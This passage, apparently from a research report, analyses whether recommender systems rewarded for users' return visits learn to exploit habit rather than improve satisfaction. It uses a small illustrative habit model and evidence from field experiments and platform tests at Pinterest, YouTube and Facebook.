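A policy trained in RecSim or KuaiSim cannot learn to bring people back by building a habit, because neither simulator has a habit variable. A policy might find histories that raise KuaiSim's activity estimate, but the increase would probably come from a quirk of the network.

Simulated users built on language models do not fill this gap. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), the simulated user infers how tired, curious and bored it is, then chooses an action, which may be to exit. This gives the user reasons to leave a session, but a model of habit would also need to make the user return for another.

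Policies trained in KuaiSim don't build habits, but the same algorithm still could on a live app, where RLUR learns from real people, who do form habits. Suppose the app notifies users whenever a creator they follow posts something. RLUR could then shorten return times by giving more weight to predicted follows, even if the videos got no better. Its reward wouldn't distinguish this from an improvement in the recommendations.

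KuaiSim also doesn't show repeated checking within a day, which is one of the most likely signs of habit, but RLUR's live objective counts each of those visits. An algorithm that encouraged this checking could pass every test in KuaiSim and behave quite differently after launch.

### A small model of habit

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let p be the chance that a user visits on any given day:

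p = 0.2 + 0.3s + ηh

Here s is the user's satisfaction, from 0 to 1, h is the strength of their habit, and η sets how much habit affects visits. Suppose that each day h moves 5% of the way towards k if the user visits, and 5% of the way towards 0 if not. The number k, also from 0 to 1, is the strength of the cues to return, such as notifications or a streak that the user would break by missing a day. Since the user visits on a share p of days, habit settles at an average of h = kp. Putting this into the first equation gives

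p = (0.2 + 0.3s)/(1 − ηk)

We can compare a satisfying policy, with s = 0.8 and weak cues (k = 0.2), to a cue-heavy policy, with s = 0.3 and strong cues (k = 0.9).

| Effect of habit (η) | Daily chance of a visit, satisfying policy | Daily chance of a visit, cue-heavy policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

KuaiSim in effect corresponds to the first row, where the satisfying policy easily beats the cue-heavy one. The cue-heavy policy overtakes it near η = 0.44. If habit is stronger than that in real people, an algorithm that learns from their visits will select the cue-heavy policy, even though it leaves them much less satisfied. (The formula is invalid for the cue-heavy policy above η = 0.79, where p would exceed 1.) Researchers can estimate the strength of habit from field experiments but not from KuaiSim.

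A service still has a reason to satisfy people when their visits depend partly on habit. Each extra visit strengthens the habit, which leads to more visits, so habit amplifies the effect of satisfaction. At η = 0.6, raising s by 0.1 adds 0.034 to p under the satisfying policy and 0.065 under the cue-heavy one. A service that could raise both satisfaction and cues would do so, but the two conflict when it has to choose, for example, between a good video that is complete in itself and a weaker one that ends on a cliffhanger.

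The model also shows that a longer test isn't always safer. Suppose η is 0.6 and a service switches from the satisfying policy to the cue-heavy one. Satisfaction drops at once while habit is still weak, so the chance of a visit falls from 0.50 to 0.35. As habit builds, the chance returns to 0.50 after about 33 days and then rises toward 0.63. The service would therefore reject the cue-heavy policy after a two-week test but choose it after a three-month test. The chocolate and kale example had the opposite problem, because chocolate looked good at first and did its harm later.

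### Telling habit from satisfaction

Return times alone can't separate a satisfied user from a habitual one. With η = 0.6, for example, a user with s = 0.8 and k = 0.2 visits on half of all days, and so does a user with s = 0.3 and k = 0.7. The second user's visits would cluster slightly more because each visit strengthens the habit, but a run of good videos would also cause clusters.

Other evidence would separate them. In the model, the two users look like this:

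| Measurement | Satisfied user | Habitual user |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chance of a visit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Satisfaction, if a survey measures it well | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a visit long after the service removes all cues | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Chance of a visit on the first day after a forced 30-day break | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Each measurement has weaknesses. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A service could randomly switch off notifications for some users, but notifications also carry information. If visits fall because people no longer hear that a friend has sent them a message, the fall doesn't show that they had been coming out of habit. After a break, people may stay away because they have found another app they like more. It would help to combine a survey with at least one of the experiments, and to look for people who report low satisfaction and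 visit much less when the cues stop.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a service can learn what people value from the times of their visits and the items they saw. In their model, each session temporarily raises the rate of later visits for two reasons, one impulsive and one based on how useful the session was:

rate(t) = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)))

The sum runs over past sessions at times t′, and μ is the rate of visits that no earlier session caused. α₁ is the expected number of extra visits that a session triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the expected number it triggers by being useful. Both depend on the items in the session. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster. In their main simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time about 2% of the impulsive effect and 37% of the useful effect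 remain.

They prove that both effects can be recovered from enough data if the effects fade at different rates and the items are varied enough. The proof also assumes that the items a user sees do not depend on when the user visited before. A recommender that adapts to recent history would violate this assumption.

The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the method only assumes that the slow one is usefulness. Habit is also slow, so the method would tend to count it as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which people's visits may have little to do with their experience. They also test the method only on synthetic data generated by the same model. The method may well help against clickbait, whose pull fades quickly, but it does not protect against apps that people open automatically.

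### The case for rewarding returns

Return time still has advantages over clicks. A misleading thumbnail can get a click before the user finds out that the video is bad. Getting that user to come back the next day is harder, because they remember the disappointment and have other things to do. A reward for returns can therefore penalize content that people click on and then regret.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan give a more exact version of this argument. Their reflective self decides whether to open the service at all, and the impulsive self can only prolong a visit. The reflective self has wanted items worth v each, could get W per item's worth of time elsewhere, and after each item has a chance 1 − q of having seen enough. If m is the chance that the impulsive self carries on after any given item, a visit's expected net value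 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The first part is the gain from items the person wants, and the second is the loss from staying too long. The table uses v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Pull of the content (m) | Average items per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None, the person stays away | 0 |

A service that measured only session length would see steady improvement as m rose, until people suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull changes, sessions are always longest at the point where a visit is worth nothing to the user. This can happen even if the service's operators want to help users, since they may mistake longer sessions for happier people. Rewarding the service for return visits would at least stop it from making visits worse than nothing.

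### The case against

In the same model, this is little protection. The person comes back whether a visit is worth 5 or only just above 0, so rewarding returns gives the service no reason to prefer the first. If the reward also includes watch time, as RLUR's does, the service has a reason to move down the table, because in this model the longest sessions that still bring the person back are worth almost nothing to them.

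Agarwal and colleagues object that people can visit less often without quitting, and in their model the rate of visits rises with their usefulness. This makes return visits more informative, since a service that made visits less useful would lose some of them well before people quit.

A more serious objection is that opening the app may itself be impulsive. The case for returns depends on this being a considered decision, but Agarwal and colleagues themselves give picking up a phone to check for notifications as an example of an impulsive act. In the last row of the table, a visit would be worth −0.67, so the reflective self stays away. If a notification gets the impulsive self to open the app anyway, the person is worse off, but the service records a successful return.

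Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish the pull in their model from addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from later use. In their model, past visits don't change how a person responds to later ones. The model therefore shows how people can stay longer than they want, but not how months of use might make them want a service less but open it more.

Companies often have little financial reason to distinguish users who return out of satisfaction from those who return out of habit, because in the short run a habitual visit can earn as much as a satisfying one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Its income depends heavily on how much people use the app, and includes commissions on gifts to live-streamers and on products sold through videos. The platform's business goals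 also determine the weights in its ranking.

Habitual returns are not always harmful, though. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) mentions a talk by the creator of the language app Duolingo on making learning as addictive as social media. Someone who wants to learn Spanish may be glad of a daily streak, even on evenings when they practise only to keep it going. A habit's value depends on whether people would endorse it on reflection, and return times don't show that either.

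### Adding satisfaction to the reward

One remedy is to reward satisfaction directly as well as return visits. In the habit model with η = 0.6, suppose the reward is p + ws, where w is the weight on satisfaction. The satisfying policy earns 0.50 + 0.8w and the cue-heavy one earns 0.63 + 0.3w, so the service chooses the satisfying policy only if w is above about 0.26.

Multiplying p and s avoids the need to find the right weight. The product counts visits in proportion to how satisfying they are, and is 0.40 for the satisfying policy and 0.19 for the cue-heavy one. The satisfying policy scores higher than the cue-heavy one at every value of η for which the formula makes sense.

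Both versions need a measure of satisfaction that habit and temptation do not inflate. KuaiSim's immediate reward would not do, because a cue-heavy policy could collect plenty of clicks. Anwar and colleagues propose using ratings together with choices. In their model, each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the person gets from it, and a temptation value t, which is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest

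λu + (1 − λ)t

and their ratings depend on a similar mixture with a larger λ, because rating something takes more thought than choosing it. Where people rate an item lower than their choices would suggest, temptation probably explains part of the difference. Ratings are not a pure measure of enrichment in this model, but they are closer to it than clicks.

The recommender's objective is then to maximize the enrichment people actually consume, which is different from recommending the most enriching items. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a user is choosing between a recommended video and scrolling through another app.

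| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Comedy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Scrolling elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Revising for an exam | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.46 |

If the recommender offers only the documentary, the user scrolls elsewhere and gets 0.1. If it offers the comedy, the user watches it and gets 0.6. One of the paper's three authors similarly ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where they had fewer alternatives.

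The answer changes if the user would otherwise be revising for an exam. Either video would draw them away from something better, so the recommender should offer nothing. A policy rewarded for returns or watch time would never learn to do this.

Anwar and colleagues report that, on synthetic data and film ratings, their method beat both recommenders that take choices at face value and those that recommend only by enrichment. The model suits services such as Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than short-video feeds, where the next item simply appears. Few people rate short videos, so a service would need surveys or signals such as a "show me less of this" button.

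### Adding habit to the simulator

Another remedy is to give simulated users habits, so that researchers can see whether a policy exploits them. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, built such a simulator. Their users value each action by a weighted average:

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

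The planned value comes from thinking ahead about where an action leads, while the habitual value comes only from past rewards. When β is low, users repeat what has felt good before. For example, a short visit to social media has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which can have bad aftereffects.

In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, an earlier version of this work, the recommender learned which of four kinds of content gave users the best rewards, and this could draw them into addictive behaviour. Planning protected users who understood their situation. But when the researchers hid the healthy state from users, many more became addicted, even those who gave planning and habit equal weight.

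Livella and colleagues then tried to reduce addiction by pairing two modules, one rewarded when users accept recommendations and the other rewarded when users avoid content and penalized when they stay too long. With a recommender rewarded only for engagement, most users for whom nearly all content was addictive became addicted. Adding the opposing module reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform. Updating both modules after every interaction gave the best results, substantially reducing addiction and keeping more users in a pattern of moderate use.

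These simulations show that a policy can find and exploit habits when a simulator contains them, and that a different reward can counteract this. Because the users are synthetic, the results don't establish how large either effect would be in practice. "Addicted" here means only that users choose short-term rewards too often for their own long-term good.

A realistic version would have to fit habit to data. Xu and colleagues partly did this with AddictSim, whose predictions of watch time per session had 11% to 12% less error than those of the best alternative training method. They also found large differences between users. Earlier watching had almost no effect on the appeal of the next video among people with fewer than 100 views, and the largest effect among those with 100 to 200. A single value of η for everyone would miss such differences. However, their measure covers only effects within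 a session.

A researcher could add ηh to the chance of returning in KuaiSim and let h grow with each visit. Logs of return times alone can't determine η or the strength of the cues, for the reasons above, and KuaiRand's random insertions varied the videos but not the cues. To estimate them, a service would need to vary notifications or other cues at random and record who came back. It would also need to count separate visits within a day, or it would miss much of the habit.

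A simulator that models habits could also help a company exploit them. If η is high and the reward is still return time, a policy trained in the simulator will learn to build users' habits before deployment. Unless the reward changes too, a habit variable is therefore safer for testing policies than for training them.

### Limiting cues

A service could instead limit the cues, for example by capping notifications or removing streaks. In the habit model, this works without any measure of satisfaction. If every policy has the same maximum cue level k and uses all of it, the denominator 1 − ηk is the same for every policy. Habit still brings people back, but it no longer affects how the policies rank, so the policy with the highest satisfaction brings the most people back.

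Listing every cue is hard in practice. If the service restricts notifications, a recommender can still favour serials that end on cliffhangers, or creators who post at the same time every day. A limit on notifications could even increase the reward for finding such substitutes. The service would need to keep checking whether visits were rising while satisfaction was not.

Removing everything that draws people in would also go too far. Kleinberg and colleagues consider content that becomes more enjoyable as its pull, m, increases. If an item's value in their model is 1.2 + 0.4m, with W and q as before, a visit is worth 2 with no pull, 3 when m is 0.5, and nothing when m reaches about 0.84. They compare features such as autoplay to a host who keeps refilling a bowl, which guests may welcome if it holds salad and regret if it holds crisps. The right limit on pull therefore depends on the content,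 and a service could start by letting people choose which cues to keep.

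## Whether people who return are satisfied: evidence from real users

The small habit model used an invented number for the strength of habit. Field experiments give some idea of the real strength. They also show that people return for reasons other than satisfaction and habit, and that better content can bring people back, though sometimes only after a typical company test would have ended.

### Paying people to use their phones less

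In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for roughly three months in 2020. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks.

While the offer lasted, people offered money to stay away from the apps used them 56 minutes a day less than the others, a cut of 39%. The gap was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes a day in the next three. Nobody was being paid to stay away by then, so the remaining gap reflects the effect of earlier use on later use.

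Allcott and colleagues describe this effect with a stock of past use, s, which changes from one three-week period to the next:

s_next = ρ(s + x)

Here x is use in the current period and ρ is the share of the stock that carries over. If each unit of the stock adds λ to use, the cut of 56 minutes should lead to later cuts of

19 = λρ × 56

12 = λρ × 19 + λρ² × 56

These equations give ρ ≈ 0.29 and λ ≈ 1.16, so an extra minute a day now leads to about 20 extra seconds a day over the next three weeks. The effect of a lasting change compounds, eventually reaching 1/(1 − λρ/(1 − ρ)), or about 1.9, times its initial size.

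Economists call this habit formation, but the term covers more than a tendency to return regardless of satisfaction. Someone who has been away for three weeks may also have lost track of conversations or find that the recommendations fit less well. In a later brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), the same researchers point out that habit formation can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user.

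People knew about the habit and predicted quite accurately how long the drop in use would last, but they hardly acted on this knowledge. When they learned three weeks ahead that they would be paid to cut down, they barely cut down in advance, although doing so would have made the paid reduction easier. Their response was 12% of what the model predicts for people who take habit fully into account. Opening an app today is therefore poor evidence that someone accepts the habit it will strengthen.

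### Limits that people set for themselves

In the same experiment, a randomly chosen 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Without being paid to, 78% of them set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone content with their own use would have little reason to do.

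Allcott and colleagues estimate that 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, came from self-control problems, meaning people used the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. They attribute about half of the 48 minutes to habit amplifying the initial effect. But if habit works as their model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown by about two thirds over the 12 weeks. It shrank slightly, possibly because people lost some motivation to keep to their limits. The 48-minute estimate depends heavily on the model, unlike the 22-minute effect of the limits, which was measured.

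Paying people to use the apps less raised an index of well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they concentrated better and felt less distracted. Happiness and life satisfaction did not change significantly. The time people gave up was evidently worth less than $2.50 an hour to them, but the rest of their use may have been worth more. Most participants thought their phone made their life better, and 19% thought it made their life worse.

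Participants also varied widely around these averages. According to estimates in the 2026 brief, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A policy trained on everyone's returns would learn from both groups without distinguishing between them.

A newer study of short videos reaches a similar conclusion. Renjie Bao of Princeton estimates that paying users of a US short-drama platform watch 82.1% more than they intended, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). Bao infers their intentions from which top-up offers they choose, so the estimate assumes that these purchases reflect how much they planned to watch. Temptation lasts an estimated 11.2 minutes on average, much longer than a one-minute episode, so viewers are usually still tempted when they decide whether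 to watch the next one.

### Returning because everyone else does

People may also keep using a service because leaving while others stay would be worse. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 1,000 US college students, using choices with real money at stake. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first if others kept their accounts and then if all participating students deactivated theirs.

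According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, users wanted an average of $59 to quit TikTok by themselves and $47 to quit Instagram by themselves. But they would have paid an average of $28 and $10, respectively, to have everyone quit, themselves included.

Compared with a campus where no one uses TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off when everyone uses it and would be $87 worse off if they alone quit. Staying is therefore the better choice even for someone who wishes the app did not exist. In a 2026 brief on the same experiment, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth identify fear of missing out as a key reason.

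Not all users were worse off because of the platforms. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which covers the 2024 version of the study, puts the share at 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram. The results also come from students, who may feel more pressure to keep up with their classmates than older users do.

These users would look loyal in a log. Changing the quality of one person's recommendations would not reveal why that person stays, because everyone else would still be on the platform. KuaiSim cannot represent these users because each simulated user's return does not depend on anyone else's.

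Experiments that remove people's access to social media have found small gains in well-being. Allcott and colleagues cite one from 2020, in which four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and one from 2025, in which five more weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05. Participants still miss out if their friends remain on the service, so removing everyone's access could have a larger effect.

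### Better content can take months to pay off

The evidence so far shows that people can return without being satisfied, but it does not show that satisfaction has no effect on returns. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers evidence on this from public sources and a workshop whose 18 participants represented seven major platforms and other organizations.

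They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back more than showing posts in chronological order. Clicks and watch time therefore help predict what people will return for. But adding measures of quality can improve retention further, even when it reduces engagement somewhat at first. These measures, such as scores for clickbait or spam, don't depend on who is viewing the item.

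| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality measures for a test group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks as a goal in 2012 | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

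Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos would probably have failed a test that short, and Facebook's removal of quality measures would probably have passed.

Only YouTube's 2012 change has a reported effect on retention itself. Watch time and activity can rise even if people don't return more often, because they may stay longer on each visit. The results come from company statements, a leaked document and books, and Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

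One possible explanation for the delay is that people need time to notice that content has got worse. Another is that habit keeps them coming back for a while after they notice. If habit is the cause, quality would still matter to these users, but a simulator in which they respond to it immediately would be inaccurate.

### Asking people what they thought

A service can also ask users about a particular item, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a model to predict the answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and the result depended on how the question was worded. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence that ranking by such answers improves retention.

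The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation in the actual answers. If ranking by these predictions gives disappointing results, the cause could be poor predictions of satisfaction rather than a weak link between satisfaction and returning.

Satisfaction with a whole platform is even harder to change. When Facebook began favouring "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% in a 2018 test. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the changes and a group that had gone six months without them.

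Detecting small changes in satisfaction requires very large surveys. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers per group. For a difference of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. A ranking change that raises retention by a few hundredths of a percent could easily raise or lower satisfaction by less than 0.01 standard deviations without anyone noticing.

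Questions about individual posts are more sensitive. When Facebook used the small "x" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%. This suggests that KuaiSim's reward, which almost ignores dislikes, leaves out useful evidence about satisfaction, even though dislikes are rare.

### Views that people regret

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, tried to stop a recommender from learning from clicks that end in disappointment. They use "tolerance" to mean continuing with something after realizing it is not interesting. In one of their surveys, with 2,879 valid responses from a Chinese site for software developers, 59% said that spending a lot of time on such content left them frustrated or feeling they had wasted their time. 70% said they would eventually quit a platform if this kept happening,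 though people who say this may not actually quit.

The researchers then changed how a Chinese video platform trained its ranking model, which had counted any click as a success. Under the new rule, a click counted fully only if the viewer watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. Other clicks counted as failures in two test groups and as partial successes in two others. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for seven days.

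| How shorter views counted | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, group 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Failure, group 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Partial success, group 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Partial success, group 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Retention rose in all four groups while time on the platform fell in three, as one would expect if the change removed videos that wasted people's time. A policy rewarded for watch time would have learned to avoid that change.

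The gains are much larger than RLUR's, but much less certain. In group 3, the daily change in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. With swings this large, none of the four gains is statistically significant individually. The 28 daily changes average about +0.49%, with a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points if the days are independent. A real gain is therefore likely, but its size is unclear. Zou and colleagues did not measure satisfaction in the experiment, so the idea that shorter visits were better is an interpretation.

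### Pinterest's alternatives to return time

Pinterest, where people find and save images called Pins, has tried signals that reveal more about why someone returns. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes training Pinterest's ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and later go back to it. A revisit counts if the user opens the saved Pin within a week, or scrolls past it in their own collection on the day they saved it. Each revisit is tied to a particular Pin, so credit for it doesn't have to be divided among everything the user saw, as it does with a return time.

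The live test ran from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. The number of active users rose by 0.10% and total time by 0.39%. People opened saved Pins within a week 1.18% more often, but they also saved 0.94% more Pins, so much of the increase may reflect more saving. But the number of people who revisited rose by 1.42%, compared with 0.64% for the number who saved.

Going back to a saved recipe is better evidence that someone had a purpose than opening an app is. But revisits are an imperfect measure of satisfaction, because some good content is useful only once. In the test, saves rose most in topics with a high predicted chance of saving and revisiting, such as beauty and architecture, and fell in finance and health. Someone who followed a health Pin's advice and didn't need to see it again would have counted as less of a success than someone who kept going back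 to architecture Pins.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), also at Pinterest, looked for behaviour that predicts lasting returns. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and compared the roughly 4% who then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks with the rest. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were both associated with a higher chance of becoming more active. Several measures of light browsing were too, but after the researchers adjusted for how many Pins people saw, those measures were associated with a lower chance.

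They turned these findings into three rewards and tested them on the home feed:

| What the reward captures | Sessions with a meaningful action | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% (downloads and screenshots) | +0.10% |
| A penalty for opening a Pin and leaving it almost at once | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Engagement with a Pin outside the user's known interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

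The first reward also raised the number of weekly active users by 0.1%. A "meaningful action" can be as little as opening a Pin or searching, so these sessions include quick, habitual checks as well as satisfying visits.

The penalty initially applied to any view shorter than a second. Home-feed results improved overall, but retention and engagement later worsened among users outside Pinterest's core group. Lowering the threshold to half a second for those users fixed this. In the revised test, people also hid and reported fewer Pins. Hides and reports are the closest thing to a measure of dissatisfaction in either Pinterest paper, and neither paper includes a survey of user satisfaction.

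Wang and colleagues also found that people return sooner after longer sessions. The median return time was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. People with a strong habit may stay longer and return sooner, so lengthening someone's session would not necessarily bring them back faster.

Applying the rewards to notifications raised weekly active users by about 0.11%. In this case, the ranking model chose the notifications that prompted people to return. The better notifications may have told people about more things worth seeing, or they may have been harder to ignore. The number of active users does not distinguish between these explanations.

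### Which experiment could set the strength of habit

These studies differ in what they compare, and therefore in what they can tell a simulator's designer.

| Evidence | What differed | What it identifies | Reports of satisfaction or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest's analyses of who returns | Users, in many ways at once | Correlation between users | None |
| Live tests at Pinterest, YouTube, Facebook and Zou and colleagues' platform | The ranking | Effect of a ranking change | Only in some Facebook tests |
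| Facebook and Instagram deactivation | Access | Effect of removing access | Well-being |
| Bursztyn and colleagues' choices | Whether others would also leave | Value of the service, alone and together | Indirect, through money |
| Allcott and colleagues' payments | Use during three weeks | Effect of past use on later use | Well-being |

The payment experiment is the best starting point for estimating the strength of habit, because it changed people's past use and then removed the reason for the change. Ranking tests cannot separate habit from satisfaction, since a better ranking may increase both. If the 1.9-fold amplification carried over to visits, the habit model's η would be about 0.53 when cues are as strong as under the cue-heavy policy. That would be high enough for the cue-heavy policy to bring in more visits than the satisfying one.

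That value would be a rough guess for a short-video app. Allcott and colleagues measured minutes across several apps, whereas a return module needs the number of separate visits to one. Their estimate also includes the effect of any learning or social ties people lost while away. A service could get a better estimate by paying a random group to open its app less often for three weeks, then counting how often they opened it afterwards. Randomly switching off notifications as well would show how much of the lasting effect depended on cues.
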